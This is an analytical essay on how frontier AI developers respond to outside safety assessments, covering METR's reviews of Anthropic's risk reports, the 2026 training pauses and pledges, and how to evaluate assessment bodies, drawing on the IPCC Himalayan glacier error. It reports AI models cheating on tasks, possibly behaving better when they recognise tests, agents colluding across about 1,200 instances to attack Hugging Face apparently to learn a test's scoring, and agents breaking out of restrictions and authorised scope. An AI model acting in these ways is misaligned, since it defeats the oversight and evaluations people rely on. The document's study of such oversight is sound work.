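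An assessment body can't create a regulator, but it can look for alternatives while it measures the danger. It can also ask each company to publish a conditional promise, such as to delay a product if the assessed risk exceeds 5%, its main rivals make the same promise, and an inspector can check that they keep it. A firm that fears being the only one to hold back risks little by signing, because the promise doesn't bind it until the others have signed too. Such an agreement may count as collusion under competition law, so the companies should get the authorities' approval before anyone needs to rely on it.

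## What AI developers have done with outside assessments

A frontier developer can respond to an outside assessment in four increasingly demanding ways. It can give the assessor access, publish the result, promise to act on it, or change a decision because of it. Company announcements often don't distinguish between these, so a developer that has only given access can sound accountable while remaining free to ignore the findings.

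| Developer | Access given | Publication | What its safety framework promises | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Unredacted risk reports, internal data, staff interviews | METR publishes its reviews, sometimes with redactions | Outside review of risk reports in some circumstances | Revised a risk report, rebuilt a safeguard |
| OpenAI | Unreleased models, sometimes with their unedited reasoning | Summaries at launch, longer reports with OpenAI's approval | Outside tests when OpenAI thinks them warranted | Changed a test method, fixed security flaws |
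| Google | Internal models, for METR's four-company report | That report | Outside involvement at the company's discretion | No clear public example |
| Meta | Internal models, for the same report | That report | Outside experts help to identify threats | No clear public example |

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) shows that assessors can have extensive access to a model without being free to publish what they find. Before the launch of GPT-5, outside organisations tested the model's skill at hacking, deception and planning laboratory work, and several could read its unedited reasoning. They could publish only after OpenAI had approved the text for confidentiality and accuracy. OpenAI's sample contract also treats the assessor's own work and the terms of the agreement as confidential. Because many findings are matters of judgement, the accuracy check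 lets the company contest them before anyone else reads them.

The same document describes one of the best-recorded cases of a developer taking outside advice. Before releasing gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods instead, over several weeks. It changed the training process on their advice and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. The advice affected how OpenAI measured the danger, but there is no sign that it affected the decision to release the models.

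Government testers have changed products more directly. In September 2025, OpenAI said that American testers had found a way for an attacker to take control of the computer its ChatGPT Agent was using, and that it had fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic said the same month that it had restructured one of its safeguards because of an attack government testers had found. The companies probably responded quickly because the findings were specific and easy to act on.

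An outside assessor came closest to vetoing a release in May 2025, when Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic released a later version after more training. But Anthropic's own staff had seen similar problems in early versions, so the company might have changed the model even without Apollo's advice.

### What the safety frameworks say about outside review

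If a developer promised to heed an assessor, the promise would be in its safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 published frameworks in December 2025. All 12 had some provision for accountability, nine gave conditions for halting a deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Under the four largest developers' frameworks, however, the company itself decides whether those conditions apply.

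Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Version 3 centers on regular risk reports and requires outside review of them only in certain circumstances. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who appoint some of its directors, can also request a review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi noted that the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report and urged it to do so next time. METR did review parts of that report, by arrangement with Anthropic. A review for the trust would go to people outside the company's management who have some power over it.

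The February rewrite also dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported. An assessor who finds the safeguards inadequate can therefore no longer cite that pledge.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, provides for outside tests if OpenAI considers them warranted and can find suitable testers. An internal safety group weighs the evidence and may ask independent experts for an opinion, but OpenAI's leadership makes the decision. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company planned to rewrite its safety rules, so these terms may change. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company decide when to involve outsiders. Meta's framework describes consulting experts about possible threats and leaves the decision to release a model to the company's own managers.

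None of the four gives an outside reviewer the power to stop anything. A financial auditor can't close a company either, but if the auditor refuses to approve the accounts, the company faces consequences it can't choose to avoid. A developer can publish a critical review of its risk report and carry on as before.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's responses to METR form the longest public record of a developer responding to one assessor. The record begins with a trial run in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of sabotage by the company's models to be very low but not fully negligible. METR agreed in a review published the same day.

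In March 2026 METR (2026) reached the same verdict on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, but with more reservations. Anthropic had relied on tests that showed no sign of dangerous goals, but METR thought the model might recognise the tests as artificial and behave better during them. METR also knew of minor misconduct that Anthropic's tests had missed. While measuring the model's abilities, it had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for its predecessor, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

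METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows what Anthropic changed. METR asked more than two dozen questions and sent a draft of its review on 25 February. Six days later Anthropic returned a revised report, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant ones was that the report did not say clearly enough what capabilities a model would need to carry out sabotage.

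METR's harder objections remained, which were that the tests might miss bad behaviour and that Anthropic had too little evidence of what the model could not do. METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of activity in its programming tool, Claude Code, instead of 10%. Numerical recommendations are especially useful because anyone can ask a year later what the number is now.

METR would have been less confident in its verdict if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Part of the evidence that the model was safe to release therefore became available only after the release, too late to help with the decision.

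METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but rejected the argument for it. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy and could no longer rule out dangerous abilities, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether modest improvements could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%.

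Five of the 16 employees first gave a higher answer. Three thought such a replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one had never directly said so. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received of these conversations, but it noted that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk.

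METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of its own tests, and because nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a field of research. If it had relied on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the missing answer, so it wrote an updated review that dropped one significant and one minor objection but kept its criticisms of the survey's design. The review appeared nine weeks after METR began work. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

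In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's 186-page report. Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was less confident in it. METR had pushed for more caution on both, but the models had also become more capable, which would have justified the changes even without a reviewer. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section in October, they changed none of their conclusions after Anthropic checked the text.

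### A threshold that may already have been crossed

METR's November review is a better test of whether Anthropic heeds an assessor, because METR questioned whether the company had crossed one of its own thresholds. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress in its models at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

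Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached this point. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR's measurements help explain why the two could differ. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate was a doubling (plausible range 1.3 to 3), and it attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The threshold of two is well inside both ranges, so whether the models are judged to have crossed it depends a good deal on who decides, which under the policy is Anthropic.

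Anthropic's public position had shifted by then. In early November, it said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already met it. METR's work inside the company may have influenced the filing. But newer models had also arrived since the summer, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose a risk it might otherwise play down.

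ETV Bharat reported that Sam McCandlish responded to METR by promising a report on where the company stood against its policy, along with new security measures. If the company accepts METR's finding in that report and links particular measures to the finding, the report will be the first good public evidence that an outside assessment triggered the safeguards in a safety framework.

Developers could make such a response routine without giving assessors a veto. A company could commit in its framework to treating a threshold as crossed if the agreed assessor finds this plausible, until the company publishes a reply with evidence. It could then no longer use uncertainty as a reason not to act.

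### Traces of forecasts and international reports

The Forecasting Research Institute says its confidential work has informed AI companies' safety policies, but this claim is harder to check. The work has mostly been about biological and cyber risks and the safeguards against them. One sceptic replied that the companies would probably have behaved the same way without it.

The frameworks' thresholds are an obvious place to look for the influence of forecasts. METR quotes nine developers' threshold definitions as of December 2025. They mostly describe what a model can do, such as helping a novice to make a known biological weapon, and none of the quoted passages cites a forecast or an international panel. This is weak evidence against the institute's claim, because a forecast can influence a threshold without being cited in it. The institute and a willing company could settle the question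 for one case by naming a clause that changed and when it changed, without revealing the advice behind it.

The evidence that the international reports influenced AI developers is weaker than it looks. In May 2024, the month the interim *International AI Safety Report* came out, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul agreed to publish safety frameworks. But some companies had begun publishing theirs in September 2023, before the report existed. METR, an assessor, says it introduced the idea that year. If so, an assessor's biggest influence on the industry has been on how companies organise their decisions. Particular decisions that an assessor changed are much harder to find.

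### What triggered the pauses of 2026

In August and September 2026, developers stopped or delayed work several times. The table gives the trigger that the company or the press reported for each decision.

| Date | Decision | Reported trigger | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI paused internal work on its model Astra that did not meet stricter controls | Its own judgement that Astra might have critical hacking abilities | Reuters |
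| 18 August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training | The Hugging Face breach | Axios |
| 31 August | Anthropic said it had halted outside hacking tests and paused some training for several weeks | The decision followed break-ins by its models at three organisations during tests | Anthropic |
| 15 September | Meta said it had delayed a model called Muse | Unspecified safety and security concerns | Mark Zuckerberg |
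| By 25 September | OpenAI paused other training and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent that got around internet restrictions, or earlier probing of government websites | Press Trust of India, Associated Press |
| 28 September | News emerged that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal* |

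Three of these decisions followed incidents, two followed a company's own assessment, and Meta gave no specific trigger. Nobody reported that an outside assessor or a panel had prompted any of them. However, companies may not always credit outsiders, and assessors may have helped design the tests that caused alarm. The UN panel published its brief on the breach four days before OpenAI's broad pause became public, but the agent's behaviour on 20 September explains that pause better.

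The investigations of the Hugging Face breach came too late to prompt the first pauses. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. On 28 July METR published the questions that outside investigators of such an incident should answer and the access they might need. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI agents, published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report and eight days after OpenAI announced its pause. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. It thought the attack was mainly a way to find out how the test was scored.

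OpenAI resumed its largest planned training run two days later. It may have waited for the investigators, or it may have finished its own checks at about the same time. The sequence suggests that outsiders could have more influence on the decision to restart. A company has to stop within hours of discovering that its agents have broken into something, and no assessor can work that fast. Deciding when to restart takes weeks, which is long enough for an outsider to check the repairs. After the September pause, OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident of its additional safeguards. It could have promised to publish an outside opinion on them before resuming.

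### Pledges and laws

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down and committed his company to embedded evaluators, outside staff who work within a developer. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI also supported the call to slow down, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with it, according to The Indian Express. A matching pledge from a rival matters because, as in the two-firm example, a company loses less by holding back if its competitor has accepted the same terms.

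Anthropic began to carry out its pledge in October by giving METR the employee-level access described earlier. Under the terms of that access, METR has no say over whether Anthropic trains or releases a model.

The White House accord of 29 September covers more companies but commits them to less. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor who reports to a committee of directors could still be useful, because the directors can overrule the managers. The auditor's usefulness will depend on who picks the auditor and whether the public sees the report.

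Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose large-scale risks. A company can skip this testing if its model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The code also requires companies to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not reached, so that evaluators have something definite to check. Most leading American developers have signed the code, but Meta refused.

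California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that promised in its framework to delay a release when an assessor objected would be legally required to do so. This also gives its lawyers a reason to advise against including the promise.

### Why developers are cautious

Developers have reasonable concerns about security, speed and the shortage of qualified assessors. Embedding evaluators in the company addresses much of the security concern, because they can work on its premises and equipment. But evaluators who spend months alongside a company's staff may come to share their assumptions, so an assessor should rotate its embedded evaluators and have colleagues outside the company review their conclusions.

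A stronger objection is that outside assessments could delay releases. METR's spring review took nine weeks, and a company that waited that long before every release could fall behind a rival that didn't. METR prefers to assess a whole company at regular intervals, which doesn't delay any particular launch. But a company could release a much more capable model the week after an assessment ends. The company and the assessor could agree in advance how large a jump in test results would require an extra review.

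Money is becoming less of a constraint on assessors. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and OpenAI offers to pay its assessors regardless of what they find, although some decline. Expertise and equipment are scarcer, and almost no one except the developers can run some dangerous experiments. Outsiders can still criticise an experiment they can't repeat, as they did in the gpt-oss review, but they have to trust the company's data. Reviewing methods should therefore be a fallback for experiments that are too costly to repeat, not a reason to refuse tests that outsiders can run.

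## Checking whether an assessment body works

Sponsors need someone to review assessors such as METR, which checks developers' claims about their models. The reviewer should first ask whether the findings were accurate, because an influential body that is wrong does more damage than one that nobody reads. The reviewer should then ask whether readers can trace each finding to its evidence, whether the body corrected its errors, whether its work changed anyone's decisions, and how much it cost.

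### Were the findings accurate?

Some climate projections are now old enough to compare with what happened. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and colleagues did this for 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed.

A climate projection combines an assumption about future emissions with a model of how the climate responds, and either can be wrong. The middle scenario of a 1988 projection by the NASA scientist James Hansen gave about 50% too much warming, largely because he had expected methane and some other gases to increase faster than they did. To test the models separately, Hausfather and colleagues also compared how much warming each one produced for a given change in greenhouse gases and other influences, and 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations.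 The 17 results aren't independent, since the projections cover overlapping decades, but nobody could adjust the projections afterwards to fit the outcome.

An AI panel's reviewer could separate the two kinds of error in the same way. Suppose the panel warns that attacks on hospitals will double if models gain a certain hacking skill. The reviewer should first check whether models gained the skill, and then whether attacks doubled. If models never gained it, the warning has not been tested.

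Most panels make few predictions even of this kind. Scoring rules can grade a forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance, but a panel that finds "low certainty" evidence of a danger hasn't predicted any event. If a larger trial later shows the danger is real, the panel may still have described the earlier evidence correctly.

A reviewer can test a panel's grades as a group. Suppose substantial new evidence appears on 40 findings that the panel graded high and 30 that it graded low, and it overturns two of the high-graded findings and nine of the low-graded ones. The failure rates are 5% and 30%, so the grades helped readers judge which findings were more likely to hold up. If the two rates had been about equal, the grades would not have helped.

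### How a false date got into an IPCC report

In 2007, the IPCC's working group on impacts reported a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if the earth kept warming at its current rate. The next sentence said they would probably shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. A careful reader could have noticed that the two sentences contradicted each other. The starting area was also wrong, because the glaciers covered only about 33,000 square kilometres.

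Yale Climate Connections (2010) traced the figures to a paper by the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov, who had expected all the glaciers outside the polar regions to shrink by that amount by 2350. In April 1999, the Indian magazine *Down to Earth* gave the date as 2035 and applied the figures to the Himalayas. The IPCC chapter repeated much of the magazine's wording and almost all of a table, including an arithmetic mistake. One glacier's retreat of 2,840 metres over 121 years had been divided by 21, which made it look almost six times as fast.

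The chapter cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF instead of the magazine. That report had the correct rate for the glacier and did not contain the figure of 500,000, so anyone who opened it would have found that it did not support all the paragraph's numbers. Yale Climate Connections speculates that an author added the citation in a hurry after a reviewer asked for more references.

Several people had questioned the false claim before publication. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review by an organisation of national science academies, found that two of the 12 expert comments on the section's second draft concerned the claim. David Saltz, an ecologist, pointed out a contradiction, writing, "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The chapter's authors acknowledged the problem but did not change the text. Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University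 pointed to research suggesting that some glaciers in the western Himalayas were growing, and the authors replied that they had been unable to get hold of it. When India's government saw the draft summary for policymakers, it called the claim "very drastic", and the authors removed it from the summary but left it in the chapter. Georg Kaser, a glaciologist writing for another IPCC working group, says he also warned the IPCC in 2006.

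Checking statements at random would probably have missed the error. If one of a report's 1,000 statements is false, a random sample of 100 has a 10% chance of including it. Following up the reviewers' objections would have worked much better. Yale Climate Connections looked at eight comments on this section that the authors said they had made revisions in response to, and found the text unchanged in five cases.

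A reviewer should therefore start by comparing such replies with the final text, then open the source behind every headline finding and a sample of the rest.

### How the IPCC responded

The claim went uncorrected for nearly three years. In November 2009, a discussion among scientists about a new glacier study led Graham Cogley, a Canadian geographer, to look up the claim's sources, according to MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010). The IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, had earlier dismissed criticism of the claim as "voodoo science", according to an article carried by Global Policy Forum.

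On 20 January 2010, more than a month after the error had become widely known, the IPCC (2010) issued a statement calling the estimates "poorly substantiated" and regretting that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence. But the IPCC began by defending the report's broader conclusion about shrinking glaciers, and it neither plainly called the date wrong nor promised a correction. Although the broader conclusion did not depend on the date, readers who wanted to know whether the glaciers might vanish by 2035 still had no clear answer.

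The IPCC's leaders blamed the delay partly on staffing. The working group that wrote the chapter had disbanded, and the main communications post was vacant. In February, people could still download the section without any warning that part of it was wrong. A new body should name someone to handle corrections after the authors have left.

In March, Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council to examine the IPCC's procedures. Its committee of 12 reported in August that the process had been successful overall but needed some fundamental changes. Drafts of the 2007 assessment had drawn about 90,000 comments, so a serious objection could easily get lost. The committee wanted the review editors, who oversee how authors handle comments, to pick out the most important ones and require a detailed answer to each. It also recommended a conflict of interest policy and an executive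 committee that could approve minor corrections between the IPCC's annual meetings. The executive committee would include three independent members, some of them from outside climate science.

The IPCC acted on much of this advice. In October 2010, it agreed to adopt recommendations on uncertainty, the use of literature that had not been peer reviewed, and the handling of possible errors (IISD, 2010). It then set up an executive committee and adopted a conflict of interest policy (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 10–13 May 2011*, 2011). In June 2012, after adopting a communications strategy, the IPCC announced that it had finished implementing the council's recommendations.

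But it had not adopted all of them as written. *IPCC Sabotages an Interacademy Recommendation* (2011), a post on Climate Audit, a blog that often criticises the IPCC, objected that the new committee lacked the independent members the review had recommended. "Sabotages" is a strong word, but the objection is fair because insiders now decide how to handle their own organisation's mistakes. When a body says it has implemented a review, the reviewer should compare its new rules with the original recommendations.

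Hughes and colleagues list the IPCC's procedure for handling errors among the ways the panel copes with political pressure. To judge whether such a procedure works, a reviewer needs a public log of when each error was reported, acknowledged and corrected.

### A survey question that changed its meaning

The Forecasting Research Institute responded more openly to a smaller error in 2025. Its first report on LEAP, the monthly survey of AI experts, said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would best match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP's own panelists would choose the rapid scenario at the end of 2030, a question the blogger Yarrow Bouchard quoted in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025).

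An expert's estimate of the chance of rapid progress can differ a lot from her estimate of the share of the panel that will choose "rapid". Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best answer to the survey's question is then 26%, the average of 90% and 10% weighted by her beliefs. A second expert might be certain that progress will be slow but expect 26% of the panel to misjudge it. Both would answer 26%, although they disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is.

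In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal credits Bouchard with finding the mistake and describes raising it with the institute. The institute corrected the wording in three places. It defended the question itself, arguing that a vote by the panel can settle a forecast, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. It also pointed out that the report's main findings had other support.

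Those are reasonable points, but rewording the report could not show what the respondents had meant. At least one of them, a superforecaster, said he had misread the question. titotal suggested asking experts directly how likely rapid progress is and adding a separate question that can be scored. A reviewer should therefore check whether a correction fixed the evidence as well as the wording. The institute had an easier job than the IPCC, though, because it could change its report without asking any government.

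### Did anybody decide differently?

Studies of uptake show how hard it is to prove that an assessment changed a decision, but a reviewer can rule out many false claims. Suppose a panel reports in March that AI agents often get past a common safeguard, and in June a ministry requires companies to add a second one. The reviewer could investigate the connection in four steps:

1. Collect dated drafts, minutes and emails, and find out when the second safeguard first appeared. If it was in a January draft, the March report did not inspire it, unless officials had seen an early copy.
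2. Look for details that probably came from the panel, such as an unusual threshold.
3. Interview the official who wrote the rule and someone who opposed it. Ask what changed between the drafts before mentioning the panel, because people tend to give the answer they think an interviewer wants.
4. List rival explanations, such as an incident in April or a similar rule in a neighbouring country, and look for the evidence that each would have left.

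The report still had influence if the ministry would otherwise have acted a year later or with a weaker rule. It also had influence if the ministry left a rule alone because the panel found little danger. To catch such cases, the reviewer should start from a list, made before the report came out, of decisions that officials expected to make. If the reviewer asks the panel for examples instead, the panel is likely to offer its successes.

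Counting citations is much easier but can be very misleading. Journalists widely quoted the 2035 claim, so it would have scored well. Officials sometimes cite a report to justify a decision they had already made, and they may act on a confidential briefing without citing anything. Citations are still useful for finding people to interview.

### What did it cost?

An assessment body's budget doesn't include unpaid work. More than a thousand scientists volunteer for an IPCC assessment. If its authors spent 15 minutes on each of the 90,000 comments, that alone would take 22,500 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work for one person. The reviewer should estimate the unpaid hours and ask whether a shorter report, or a few commissioned papers, could have informed the same decisions.

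The InterAcademy Council did its review under a $950,000 contract, which would be far too much for a small panel. Two outsiders could do most of the checks described here in a few weeks if they had full access to the comments and a list of planned decisions.

### A scorecard

Here is a scorecard for a hypothetical AI risk panel after two years. The sponsors set the targets before the first report, so nobody could adjust them to suit the results.

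| Test | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that held up when new evidence appeared | 80% | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Sampled statements that matched their sources | 90% | 55 of 60 (92%) |
| Confirmed errors corrected within 30 days | 80% | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Planned decisions that changed because of the panel | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Cost, with unpaid work valued at $80 an hour | $7 million | $6.8 million ($6 million and 10,000 hours) |

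The panel met four of its five targets but failed at the job it was set up to do. A single overall score would have hidden this. The interviews showed that officials had made five of the eight decisions before the relevant chapter appeared. In two other cases they read the chapter and did what they had already planned. Hiring more scientists might make the panel's findings more accurate but could also delay them. The sponsors should instead ask for shorter reports timed to particular decisions.

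With only 20 findings, the true share that would hold up could plausibly be from about 62% to 97%. One changed decision could be worth far more than $6.8 million if it prevented a serious accident, so the sponsors should look at what the decision was before they close the panel.

### Early signs of failure

Some problems are visible long before the two years end, such as chapters that no named official is waiting for and unexplained redactions.

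Another worrying sign is that the authors all come from one camp, since they may share an assumption that none of them questions. Authors of different nationalities can still belong to the same camp, so the reviewer should look at who trained, employed and funded them, and whether any of them has ever publicly disagreed with the chair.

Vague findings are easier to miss because they never turn out to be wrong. The InterAcademy Council found many in the 2007 summary on climate impacts. The summary expressed "very high confidence" that "some future impacts" of climate change would harm nearly all European regions. It also expressed high confidence that harvests in some African countries could fall "by up to 50%" by 2020, a claim that would be true even if they fell by 1%. A reviewer can ask the authors what observation, by what date, would make them withdraw a finding. If they have no answer,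 they should rewrite the finding or remove its confidence rating.
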